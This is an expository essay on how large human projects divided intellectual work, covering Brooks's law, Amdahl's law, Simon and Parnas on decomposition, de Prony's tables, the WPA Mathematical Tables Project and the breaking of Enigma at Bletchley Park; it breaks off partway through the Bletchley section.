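# How Large Human Projects Divided Intellectual Work

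## The question and how a project can answer it

Dividing intellectual work means sharing one job of thinking among several people. Some jobs are easy to divide. If a hundred clerks each add up a hundred figures from a column of 10,000, all at the same time, and one person then adds the hundred subtotals, they finish in about a fiftieth of the time one clerk would take. Finding the idea for a proof seems harder to divide. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on one idea, which is to multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one. No prime on the list divides the result, so the list must be missing a prime. That idea can't be split into a hundred parts for a hundred mathematicians to find separately. They could each look for the whole idea, which would make it likelier that one of them finds it soon, but most of them would be duplicating each other's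 work.

Most large projects divide some of the thinking among many people and rely on a few who understand the whole problem for the rest. Groups of hundreds or thousands have computed mathematical tables, read enemy ciphers, built the atomic bomb, written an operating system and proved theorems. The historical question is which parts of the thinking they were able to divide and which parts depended on a few people. People who want to forecast what many copies of one AI system could do together often use this history as evidence.

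All of these projects involve four kinds of work, which a headcount doesn't separate. Someone finds the approach, a method that will reach the goal if people carry it out. Someone divides the work, deciding what each person gets and in what form it comes back. People, often a great many of them, do the pieces. Someone joins the pieces and checks them. The clerks learned the approach in school, dividing their work takes a minute with a pair of scissors, and joining the pieces takes one more sum, whereas finding the approach is nearly all of Euclid's work.

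A task is *decomposable* if different people can finish its pieces with little knowledge of each other's work. *Interdependence* is how much the right way to do one piece depends on how the other pieces turn out. An *interface* is the agreed form in which one person hands work to the next; for the clerks it is a number on a slip of paper. An *integrator* is a person who understands enough of the whole to choose the approach, divide the work or combine the results. How many contributors have to be integrators is an open question. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in 2009 whether a crowd could find a proof together, and afterwards he suspected that even a small contribution required a grasp of the big picture. The physicist Michael Nielsen quotes him on this in *On scaling up the Polymath project*.

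### Why division has a cost

Fred Brooks, who had managed the writing of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the classic account in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that a job's cost is proportional to the number of people times the number of months, but its progress is not. People and months are interchangeable only when the workers don't need to communicate, which is true of reaping wheat but not of programming a large system.

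Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of people. The effort of coordination grows faster. If each part of the job needs separate coordination with every other part, the number of pairs among n people is n(n − 1)/2, which is 45 for 10 people and 1,225 for 50. Some work cannot be divided at all because each step depends on the one before, and Brooks thought much of debugging was like this.

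Brooks therefore proposed *Brooks's law*, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He said he was "oversimplifying outrageously", and a worked example in the same chapter gives an idea of how much he was simplifying. Three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working. About seven person-months then remain, with five trained people and one month left, so the project will miss its date.

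But five people can do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months. If training were the only loss, the enlarged team would still finish more than two weeks before the original three would have. For the product to be just as late, as Brooks concludes, the team must lose another three person-months, which he attributes to redividing the work from three parts into five and to longer testing. He doesn't measure that loss, and it must vary a lot with the job. The law should hold best for tightly interdependent work close to a deadline, and hardly at all for the clerks. Adding people more slowly may also do little harm. In the book's *Notes and References*, Brooks reports an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain a staff increase of about 30 percent a year.

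Even workers who never needed to speak to each other would run into a limit if part of the job had to happen in sequence. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, noted that about 40 percent of the instructions in real computing jobs went on housekeeping that seemed to be sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third, so housekeeping alone would hold the gain from extra processors to a factor of five to seven. Amdahl's paper has no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote out the formula that people now call *Amdahl's law*. If a share s of the work is sequential and n workers split the rest evenly, then

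speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

With s = 5% and n = 100, the speedup is 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 16.8. A thousand workers raise it to 19.6, and no number of workers can raise it to 20. So if one person has to spend a twentieth of the total labor finding the approach before anyone else can start, the other 99 help far less than the headcount suggests. Even this is optimistic, since the formula leaves out time spent on training and talking.

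Gustafson wrote the formula down to argue against the way people used it. Three programs at Sandia National Laboratories, with sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, reached speedups above 1,000 on 1,024 processors, where the formula gives a maximum between 110 and 200. They could do this because people who get more processors use them on bigger problems, with finer grids or more time steps, and nearly all the extra work is in the part that can be divided among processors. This argument works for any project that can use more of the same, such as longer tables or more cases to test, but it helps little when someone wants one particular theorem.

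### Where to cut

A project of 50 people has 1,225 pairs only if everyone must deal with everyone else. Dividing them into five groups of ten, with only the group leaders talking across groups, reduces the number to 235. This works if the leaders can tell each other everything their groups need to know about one another, which depends on the problem.

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described the kind of system for which it does work. In a *nearly decomposable* system, interactions within each part are strong, and interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles within a room. If temperatures vary throughout the building at first, each room settles to one temperature within a few hours, though the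 rooms still differ, and the whole building reaches the same temperature after some days. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes. A project with this structure can let its groups work separately for weeks, provided they occasionally exchange a few summary facts.

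Simon also used a parable to show why stable parts matter. Two watchmakers each build watches of 1,000 pieces, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds in sub-assemblies of ten that hold together. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a piece is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

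Simon thought the same was true of problem solving, including the search for a proof, which he compared to finding a way through a maze. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 100^10 combinations, and a blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to 500. Without the clicks, the search is still perfectly decomposable. A million people could each take a range of combinations and work without communicating, but they would still face some fifty trillion tries apiece. The clicks make the job feasible because each one confirms a setting before the others are found. Much of what is called finding the approach may consist of finding a way to confirm one part of a solution before the rest is known.

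In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, sorts the rotations alphabetically and prints them. Most programmers would divide it by stages, with one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. But then every module depends on how the lines are stored in memory, and if the text outgrows the memory, somebody has to rewrite all of them. Parnas's alternative gives storage its own module and lets the other modules reach the text only through a few functions, such as a request for a given character of a given word, so the same change affects only the storage module.

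Parnas's rule was to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. This lets groups start separate work sooner, because they need to agree only on the names and inputs of functions, not on the layout of shared tables.

This is slight evidence. Parnas conceded that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and the second design had been used successfully only in undergraduate class projects. Parnas also saw afterwards that the design had mistakenly fixed an order for the rotations, which the other modules did not need and which ruled out some good designs. Dividing a project well depends on guessing which decisions will change, which is hard without understanding the whole project. So when a project looks easy to divide, somebody may have done a lot of thinking earlier to make it so.

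### Reading the record

Historians and participants write up successes more fully than failures. A collaboration that failed after three weeks leaves few papers behind, so a survey of famous projects will overstate how often large groups succeed. Big data sets can have the same bias. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) covers 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers, but includes only projects that were still active when the data were collected. It would therefore miss any project that had ended because growth harmed its team.

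Credit is another source of error, because it goes to famous people. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center of the Second World War, but popular accounts focus on Alan Turing. A person's reputation may reflect what they contributed, but it also reflects whether they published, were free to talk about the work and were already well known.

Counting messages, patches or lines of code looks more objective, but it measures activity, so a patch that undoes yesterday's patch adds to the count. Gote and colleagues found that, among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling team size was associated with 22 to 30 percent less output per member, so total output still rose by roughly half. This fits Brooks's law only loosely, since the law concerns adding people to a late project and these data relate output to team size in general.

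Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, defended the opposite finding, that output in open-source projects can grow faster than the team. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) applied both sides' methods to the same 58 projects. By one method, output grew faster than team size in 55 of them, and by the other in none. The first method discarded statistically weak results, which tended to be the ones showing little effect of team size. The second included each project's first days, when a small team may upload code it wrote long before. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three earlier studies of software projects with four different data-extraction tools, and in one of the three the differences between tools were large enough to change the conclusion. Because such choices affect the results so much, the totals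 cannot show who was needed. It is also unclear whom to count as the team, since Maillart and Sornette cite research in which a core group writes up to 90 percent of the code.

A person's reputation shows, at best, what they did. Whether the project needed them depends on what would have happened without them. *Replacement evidence* is better for judging this. It includes what happened when a supposedly essential person left, moved or died, and cases where somebody else turned out to have done the same thing independently. A departure is useful because it is the nearest thing to an experiment on how the project would have gone without that person.

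Economists have used sudden deaths this way because their timing is unrelated to how the research was going. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5 to 8 percent, a modest loss given the academics' standing. MIT News reported that the drop was sharper for collaborators whose field overlapped more with the star's.

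*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at what happened to fields after their star scientists died. The stars' collaborators published about 40 percent fewer articles, according to PBS's *Does science advance one funeral at a time researchers ask*, while other scientists published 8 percent more. Within five years, the other scientists' extra articles had made up the shortfall, and those articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

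These numbers may not hold for a single project, because a research field is loosely coupled and a weapons laboratory or a half-finished proof may be much less so. The date of a departure matters too. Someone who leaves after choosing the approach and making the cuts has already done the integrator's part, so a project that then carries on smoothly is weak evidence that it could have started without them. Better evidence is which of the four kinds of work slowed down, and for how long. The duration matters because a wartime project usually cannot wait five years for outsiders to fill a gap, as a research field can.

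## Human computing teams

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a *computer* was a person whose job was to do calculations. Of all large projects, teams of computers come closest to the hundred clerks adding up a column. Every piece of the work was arithmetic, and every result was a number that the next person could use without knowing how it was calculated. Thinking should therefore divide more cleanly here than anywhere else. It did divide cleanly, but only after somebody had turned a hard mathematical problem into arithmetic, and the first famous team did that only in part.

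### The return of Halley's comet

Edmond Halley concluded in 1705 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet that returned every 75 or 76 years. He attributed the uneven intervals to the planets' gravity. The comet had passed near Jupiter in the summer of 1681, so Halley expected it to return a little late, at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759, according to the astronomer Charles Messier's *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet* (1765). The historian David Alan Grier recounts in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (2001) that Halley struggled for years to find a simple formula for the combined effects of the sun, Jupiter and Saturn, but never found one.

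The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut got further with a model that required calculating the date numerically rather than from a formula. Pecker (2015) explains in *Clairaut astronome* that Clairaut had already worked on the moon's orbit, which raises the same difficulty, and that he treated the planets' pull as a disturbance to an assumed path. According to Tournès (1998), in *The rise and development of multistep methods for the numerical integration*, he was also the first to apply a particular formula for adding up many small effects to a system of differential equations. Clairaut found the approach himself, but for the arithmetic he recruited two friends, the astronomer Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, a clockmaker's wife with a keen interest in astronomy. Grier says the three computed at one table in the Luxembourg Palace for nearly five months in 1758, though Pecker says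 Lalande and Lepaute worked on it for three years.

Lalande and Lepaute worked on Jupiter and Saturn while Clairaut worked on the comet's orbit, according to a review of Grier's *When Computers Were Human* in The New Atlantis. They could divide the work this way by assuming a path for the comet. Once everyone agrees on that path, one person can work out the comet's distance from Jupiter at one point while another works out its distance from Saturn at a different point. Combining the results is harder to share. The planets act on the comet throughout its orbit, according to History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley's Comet*, and a small change of speed near Jupiter alters when the comet reaches every later point. No one could start until Clairaut had a method.

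Messier mentions another calculation from the same decade, by the Dutch astronomer Dirck of Klinkenberg. He assumed fourteen different dates for the comet's closest approach to the sun and worked out the comet's track across the sky for each. Fourteen people could have calculated one track each, working independently. But this didn't help in choosing among the dates, and the latest of them was ten months too early.

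In November 1758 Clairaut announced that the comet's current orbit would take about 618 days longer than the previous one, so it would pass closest to the sun in the middle of April 1759. It did so on 13 March. Grier gives the predicted date as 13 April, which makes the error 31 days. That is about 0.1 percent of a 76-year orbit but 5 percent of the 618-day delay, which is the fairer comparison because Clairaut was trying to calculate the delay.

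Clairaut had warned that the small quantities he neglected might make a month's difference. He also could not have allowed for Uranus and Neptune, which were still unknown. More computers would not have helped with either problem, but they might have saved time. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell says the three worked in haste so that the result would appear as a prediction. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert dismissed the work as "more laborious than deep", which was unfair to Clairaut's method but a reasonable description of the five months of calculation.

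### De Prony's tables

In 1793 the French revolutionary government gave a much larger calculation to Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who ran the *Bureau du cadastre*, the national land-survey office. The metric reformers wanted to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, which required new trigonometric tables, and the government wanted these to be the most accurate anyone had made. De Prony later said he had planned the work after opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin factories.

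Daston (2018), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, gives the usual version of what followed. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight people trained in mathematical analysis turned the formulas into numbers and simple steps. Then 70 or 80 workers who knew only elementary arithmetic each did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day. This is a *production line*, in which each group works from the output of the group before it.

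The third group could do its part because of the *method of differences*. The squares make the simplest example:

| n | n² | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between one square and the one before it, and each second difference is the gap between two consecutive first differences. The second difference is always 2. To find 7², a worker adds 2 to the previous first difference, 11, to get 13, and then adds 13 to 36 to get 49. The next two additions give 15 and 64. The worker only needs to add, and could continue the table indefinitely without knowing what a square is.

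The same method works for any polynomial, with more columns of differences for higher powers. A logarithm is not a polynomial, so its differences never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch they come very close. For base-10 logarithms of whole numbers starting at 10,000, the first difference is about 0.0000434 and the second about −0.0000000043. The second difference changes by less than one unit in the twelfth decimal place from one row to the next, so it appears constant.

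The small discrepancies accumulate. After m rows, the error is roughly the neglected third difference, here about 0.00000000000087, times m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6. For 100 rows the multiplier is 161,700 and the error is about 0.00000014. A worker who kept the second difference fixed would have a wrong digit in the seventh decimal place by the hundredth row, and de Prony wanted to print twelve places. Somebody had to decide how many columns of differences to use, how many digits to carry and when to start again from a newly calculated logarithm. These decisions require mathematical knowledge, and a worker who only adds wouldn't know that anyone had made them.

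Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, studied the surviving manuscripts and found that the three groups did exist but that the usual story is too simple. The middle group calculated the starting logarithms and differences, gave out the sheets and checked them when they came back. Its members must also have calculated the first 10,000 logarithms, to 19 places. When de Prony died in 1839, the astronomer François Arago said that 99 percent of the tables came from laborers who could only add and subtract. That may be about right as a share of the entries, but it is a poor measure of how the intellectual work was divided.

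The bottom group was much smaller than is commonly believed. De Prony wrote in 1801 that he had employed 60 or 80 computers, but in 1832 he gave the number as between 150 and 200. Lalande, writing while the work was going on, put it at 15. Roegel concludes from the staff lists that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 at a time. The list for late 1795 has five mathematicians working on the tables, and 18 computers and verifiers.

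Roegel's rough estimate of the labor supports the same conclusion. De Prony's tables needed about 400,000 values, each calculated twice. If a computer produced 100 correct values a day, the work would take one person 8,000 days, or 16 people 500 days. Hobert and Ideler, two Berlin table-makers who also used differences, reported getting 300 results on some days, half of what Lalande reported for de Prony's entire team. Their additions were shorter, however, because their table had only seven decimal places.

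Other parts of the story are also doubtful. De Prony recalled that his teaching at the École Polytechnique had prepared him for the idea, but the school did not exist yet. Many accounts say that the computers were hairdressers who lost their work when the Revolution changed hair fashions, but Roegel thinks there may have been only two or three hairdressers among them. The comparison with pin-making is also inexact, because each of Smith's pin-makers did a different operation, whereas nearly all of de Prony's computers did the same one on different stretches of the tables, like the clerks with their column of figures.

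Two sections each did all the adding separately, so that de Prony's staff could compare the results. In the 1870s Edward Sang, who had calculated large tables of his own, argued that this was a weak check. A computer had to work through a long run of additions and would find out only at the end whether the results were right. Sang suspected that the computers had therefore compared sheets and corrected them together, in which case the two copies were not independent.

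But Sang had never seen the tables. Roegel replies that the two sets agree very closely, which he takes as a sign of good checking, and that the middle group would probably have noticed if sheets had been swapped. Copying would also produce close agreement, however, so the agreement can't settle the question. Roegel found one place where at least one person seems to have concealed an error.

He also thinks that the instructions left a good deal unspecified, even though the operations were only addition and subtraction, and that de Prony probably realized this too late. The team still finished around the middle of 1796, but nobody ever published the tables in full. The survey office lost its funding in 1799, and a plan to print the tables jointly with Britain collapsed in 1824. The title of *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) calls them a white elephant.

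### The Mathematical Tables Project

The world's largest human computing team began work in New York in 1938. It belonged to the Works Progress Administration (WPA), an American agency that created jobs for the unemployed during the Depression. *Prehistory*, a history by NIST, the US standards institute whose predecessor supported the project, puts the team's peak staff at about 450.

The agency had trouble finding a mathematician to run the project, because people saw relief work as a refuge for failures. Arnold Lowan, a physicist who taught at two local colleges, became director. He hired Gertrude Blanch, who was taking his night class. She had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell and had been keeping the books for a hat store, according to Grier's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America.

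Blanch led the planning committee. She sent assistants to three New York libraries to look for useful methods of calculation, which were scattered over a dozen fields, such as astronomy and electrical engineering. The planners then broke each calculation into simple operations and laid them out on worksheets. They worked out the starting values themselves, using the project's few secondhand adding machines. The computers filled in the rest by hand, and a separate group checked the results.

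Most of the computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two did division. According to a NIST profile of Blanch, one computer might add two numbers that another had supplied. This arrangement was closer to Smith's pin factory than de Prony's office was, because workers at the lowest level specialized in different operations and depended on each other's results.

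Few of the computers had finished high school, and many did not understand negative numbers. Blanch's committee got around this by having them write positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red. The rules, posted on the wall, were that black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and anyone with one of each should hand the sheet to Group 2. To add −7 and −5, a computer added a red 7 to a red 5 and wrote a red 12. Adding 7 and −5 means subtracting and then deciding which color the answer should be, so that sheet went to Group 2. Most of the work could therefore be done without understanding signs, and only Group 2 needed to understand them.

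Designing the checks took as much thought as designing the worksheets. Blanch soon learned that having two or even three people calculate each number was not enough to catch errors, because people using the same method tend to make the same mistakes. So she had the computers run the method of differences in reverse, taking the differences between consecutive finished numbers, then the differences of those, and looking for breaks in the pattern.

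If two computers both write 26 instead of 25 for the square of 5, comparing their sheets will not reveal the error. A checker can find it using only subtraction. The squares run 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 36, 49, 64, and their second differences run 2, 2, 3, 0, 3, 2 when they should all be 2. The irregular differences are centered on the bad entry, so the checker knows where to look.

This test can miss a wrong starting value, which can make every entry wrong while leaving the table smooth. A table of n² + 1, for example, has the same differences as a table of n². The remedy is to calculate at least some values by a second method. *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, a nineteenth-century paper about de Prony's tables, describes a table of logarithms to 28 places in which each prime number was linked to two different sets of other primes. The logarithm of 7, for instance, can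 be calculated from either 7² = 50 − 1 or 7⁴ = 2,400 + 1. An error in one calculation is unlikely to match an error in the other. Choosing these relations again requires someone who understands the function.

*The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, says that readers found few errors, if any, in the published volumes, and gives most of the credit to Blanch's organization. That isn't a measured error rate, but it is striking because, according to Grier's 2001 lecture, some of the computers had mental disabilities and some thwarted the calculations. Blanch could not assume that any one person's work was right, but her organization did not depend on that.

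The staff of 450 is poor evidence of how many people the job needed, because the WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible and so required slow methods. Most of the staff worked with pencil and paper, although desk calculators were already common. A smaller group with machines could presumably have made the same tables.

### Where the skill went

Daston argues that the middle group of de Prony's staff deserves more attention, because its members turned advanced mathematics into thousands of simple steps. People who retell the story often skip this group and go straight from the workers at the bottom to the idea of replacing them with machines. The British mathematician Charles Babbage did so in the 1820s, when he designed a machine to do the additions. He claimed that it would have cut de Prony's staff from 96 to 12. That cut would have removed the people who added and kept most of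 the planners, which supports Daston's argument.

The number of computers for each planner varied a great deal.

| Team | Planners | Computers | Computers per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Prony, usual account (Daston) | 7 or 8 | 70 or 80 | about 10 |
| De Prony, staff list of late 1795 (Roegel) | 5 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Mathematical Tables Project (MAA) | 12 | 450 | 37.5 |

These ratios are rough. The first row leaves out the few mathematicians at the top. The second counts verifiers as computers and comes from a time when most of the work on the tables was over. The third reflects the WPA's hiring policy. Even so, a dozen planners kept 450 people supplied with work, because one tested worksheet design can serve for thousands of entries in a table. More computers can therefore make a bigger table, which is almost exactly Gustafson's argument about processors.

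It applied less well at the British *Nautical Almanac*, which published tables for navigators. Daston writes that around 1930 the superintendent, Leslie Comrie, brought in calculating machines and cheaper staff to run them. Under the old system, he could tell one experienced man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive copy for the printer four or five months later. Under the new one, six or seven people shared the job and needed 100 to 120 different sets of instructions.

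To explain why the almanac was still a year behind schedule, Comrie told the Admiralty that preparing the work now took 20 or 30 percent of the whole effort. If one supervisor must finish all the preparation before anyone else can begin, Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to between 3.3 and 5 times, however many operators the office hires. In practice, some preparation can overlap with the calculating, and good instructions can be reused the next year. Dividing the labor still saved money, since the new methods cost at least 20 percent less. But the man who had done the moon transit alone had always planned his own work, and Comrie now had to plan it for him and write the plan down.

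The sources include no case in which one of these teams lost its chief planner halfway through, so there is little evidence of how replaceable the planners were. According to the MAA article, visitors often toured the New York project, then went home and set up similar groups without crediting it, so mathematicians elsewhere could copy the system once they had seen it working. But the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the project's mathematical staff had important skills and would be hard to replace.

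Some of the computers also learned those skills. Blanch ran lunch-hour classes that began with elementary arithmetic and progressed beyond calculus. Many of the people who wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which became a standard reference, had learned their mathematics in these classes and on the project's computing floor. Planners and computers differed partly in training, and a few years could make up some of that difference.

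The war changed the kind of work the project did. The WPA ended its support in early 1943, and the project shrank and moved. Some staff joined the Navy's Hydrographic Office and others the government's wartime research office. Lowan looked for paid military work to keep the remaining group going. They still made mathematical tables, but they also calculated shell trajectories, navigation tables and bombing patterns for clearing minefields, and did some work for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for.

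Each new kind of problem needed a new plan, and a plan for a single bombing problem might not be useful again. Punched-card tabulators had the same weakness. They were much faster than people, but Grier notes that they lost this advantage if the operator had to spend days setting them up.

Secrecy added to the planners' work. Blanch had to remove anything from the worksheets that might help the staff guess the problem, including the physical description, the units and the assumptions behind the analysis. The computers could still do the work because they had never needed to know what their numbers meant, but they now had even less chance of noticing an absurd result. Someone who doesn't know that a number is the range of a gun in yards has no reason to question an answer of three million, so the planners also had to build checks for such errors into the worksheets.

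At the University of Pennsylvania, John Brainerd's group was building ENIAC, an early electronic computer for calculating the paths of shells. Brainerd needed highly skilled human computers to help, and he did not want Lowan's staff for this work. Instead, Adele Goldstine, who had done graduate work in mathematics, set up classes at the university and trained a new team.

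## Breaking Enigma at Bletchley Park

Blanch's computers would produce a correct table if they all followed their sheets. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house between Oxford and Cambridge, had to guess part of a German message each day before their machines could work on it. If the guess was wrong, careful work afterwards would not give an answer.

*Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations* (Grey and Sturdy, 2006) reports that Bletchley Park's staff grew from around 200 in September 1939 to 8,743 at the end of 1944. About three quarters were women. Perhaps 1,000 people did high-level work, such as codebreaking, translation, research and intelligence assessment. The others ran machines, typed, kept indexes, cooked or drove buses.

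### The machine

Enigma was a cipher machine with a keyboard and 26 lamps, one for each letter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped some pairs of letters, then through three wheels with different internal wiring. A reflector sent the current back through the wheels and plugboard by another path to light a lamp, and the operator's assistant wrote down that lamp's letter. The right-hand wheel moved one step with each keypress, so the substitution kept changing. Anyone with an identical machine and the same settings could type in the cipher text and read the original.

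Each network of Enigma users, which Bletchley called a *key*, had printed tables giving the settings for every day of the month. From December 1938 the German army and air force chose three wheels out of five and arranged them in one of 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible *wheel orders*. Three wheels with 26 positions each have 26³ = 17,576 possible starting positions. That makes about a million combinations, which a machine could search. But operators also joined pairs of letters on the plugboard. There are about 150 trillion ways to join ten pairs, and nobody could search a million times that many combinations.

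As Copeland explains in *Enigma*, the machine's reflector helped the codebreakers in two ways. It prevented any letter from being enciphered as itself, and it made every substitution reversible, so if O became Q, then Q became O at the same setting. The Germans also used the same daily settings across a network, so a codebreaker who worked them out from one message could read all of that network's messages for the day.

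### Who found the way in

Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, was the first person to break the German military Enigma. Late in 1932 he worked out the wiring inside the wheels from patterns in the groups of letters at the start of each message. He had two months of daily settings that a German agent had sold to French intelligence, and he later called these settings decisive. He also guessed correctly how the plugboard was wired to the wheels. Two other mathematicians joined him, and about half a dozen clerks did the decoding on replica machines. Early in 1938 the bureau was reading about 75 percent of the Enigma material it intercepted.

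Rejewski then designed a machine, the *bomba*, that could search one wheel order in about two hours. There were six wheel orders at the time, so the Poles built six machines. When the Germans introduced two more wheels in December 1938, the Poles worked out their wiring, but they couldn't build enough wheels to search 60 orders. They could read army and air force messages only when the original three wheels were in use, about one day in ten. In July 1939 they told the British and French everything they knew.

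The British had come close on their own. Dilly Knox, a classicist who had broken codes in the First World War, had found something like Rejewski's method for recovering the wheels' starting positions, and probably a version of his method for the wiring. But he could not work out the order in which the plugboard was connected to the wheels, which turned out to be alphabetical. Copeland thinks that without the Poles the British might not have learned the wiring until May 1940, when they captured Enigma machines in Norway. So Rejewski may have saved them about ten months. He could have saved them more, because their later methods depended on guesses that they needed old decoded messages to make.

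The Polish methods relied on the German habit of enciphering each message's starting position twice, and Knox saw that the Germans could stop doing this at any time. Most of the army and air force networks did so in May 1940. By then Alan Turing had designed the *bombe*, a much larger machine that could attack the message itself if a codebreaker supplied a *crib*, a guess at part of the original German text.

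One of Turing's examples shows how a crib got around the plugboard. When the crib KEINE ZUSAETZE ZUM VORBERIQT ("no additions to preliminary report") is lined up with the cipher text, Enigma turns E into A at both the second and fifth letters. The codebreakers did not know which letter the plugboard swapped with E. But sending that letter, E's partner, through the wheels at position 2 must produce A's partner, and sending A's partner through the wheels at position 5 must produce E's partner again. This holds for any plugboard arrangement, so the bombe joined copies of the wheels end to end, fed in a letter and tested whether the same letter came out.

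A wrong combination passes a test like this about one time in 26. If the crib contains three such loops through the letter E, a wrong combination passes all of them about one time in 17,576 (26³). Each wheel order has 17,576 positions and 26 possible partners for E, so about 26 wrong combinations will still pass. A fourth loop reduces that to about one. The loops work like the clicks in Simon's safe, because they let the codebreakers confirm the wheels and one plugboard connection before they know the others.

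Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician, improved the bombe with his *diagonal board*. The plugboard swapped letters in pairs, so if E's partner was K, then K's partner had to be E. Welchman's board built this rule into the machine's wiring, so wrong settings produced contradictions much more often. The bombe could then work with fewer than three loops, or with none if the crib was long enough. Earlier bombes could have worked without the board, but only with better cribs and more machine time. Turing quickly saw that the board would also let the machine test all 26 partners for a letter at once. Harold Keen of the British Tabulating Machine Company did the engineering. The first bombe arrived in March 1940, and the first with a diagonal board in August.

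The German navy concealed its starting positions better, enciphering them once on the machine and again by hand with secret tables of letter pairs. Nobody at Bletchley was working on naval Enigma when Turing arrived in September 1939, and some thought it unbreakable. Turing began with about 100 messages from May 1937 whose starting positions were already known, and he had worked out the system by the end of 1939.

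Turing had solved the system, but he still couldn't read current messages without the tables. In October 1940 he and his colleague Peter Twinn complained bitterly when the navy cancelled a plan to capture some documents, because they saw little hope of reading current messages for many months without them. In March 1941, about fifteen months after Turing solved the system, sailors in a raiding party took the February settings from a German trawler off Norway, and the codebreakers used them to reconstruct the tables.

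### One day's traffic

Welchman also designed much of the organization. He realized that if one broken message opened a whole network for a day, even a few successes would produce more material than the existing staff could handle. His plan, which Sale describes in *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park*, paired codebreaking sections with intelligence sections and named each after the wooden hut it worked in. Hut 6 would break army and air force Enigma and pass the results to Hut 3. Hut 8 would do the same with naval Enigma for Hut 4. Edward Travis, Bletchley's deputy head, backed the plan at once, and it changed little during the war. Welchman later said the plan was probably his greatest contribution.

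Work on a message began at a listening station. According to Smith's *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021), the interception service employed about 10,000 people, and one of its largest stations had 1,300 operators and 196 radio sets. The operators needed to take down faint Morse code accurately, but they didn't need to know German. *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding*, an account by an American unit that ran bombes near London, reports that Hut 6 received 3,000 to 4,000 messages a day.

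The Registration Room sorted the messages by key and logged them. At first, most messages carried a group of letters identifying the network, so a clerk with a list could do much of the sorting. Late in 1943 the German army and air force dropped these groups from all their networks, and within months Hut 6 had set up a special section to identify traffic, according to *The History of Hut 6*, an internal history. The work now took more skill, because the section's staff had to recognize a network by other signs, such as its call signs and frequencies.

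The sorted messages went to teams of codebreakers called *watches*, who looked for cribs, which were phrases they expected a message to contain. German operators made this easier by repeating themselves. Weather stations often began their messages with the same words, and one station reported every evening that it had lit its beacons as ordered. To find where a crib might fit, a codebreaker slid it along the cipher text and rejected any position where the two had the same letter in the same place, because Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself. A wrong position has a 25/26 chance of passing this test at each letter, so a 25-letter crib rules out about 62 percent of wrong positions.

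Anybody could learn to slide a guessed phrase along the ciphertext, but choosing the phrase took knowledge of what a particular network had sent before. In SS messages, for example, the usual abbreviation for the organization's name was XSSX, according to *The History of Hut 6*, while army messages often used SIEGFRIED SIEGFRIED. A codebreaker who confused the two could start a bombe search that was bound to fail.

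One member of the Army Watch and one of the Air Watch were always reading the openings of decoded messages, looking for new cribs and changes to old ones. Bletchley also had a punched-card section, where about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians kept an index of past messages, which Smith considers vital to finding cribs. The index made old wording easy to look up, but someone still had to judge whether a German operator would use it again that day.

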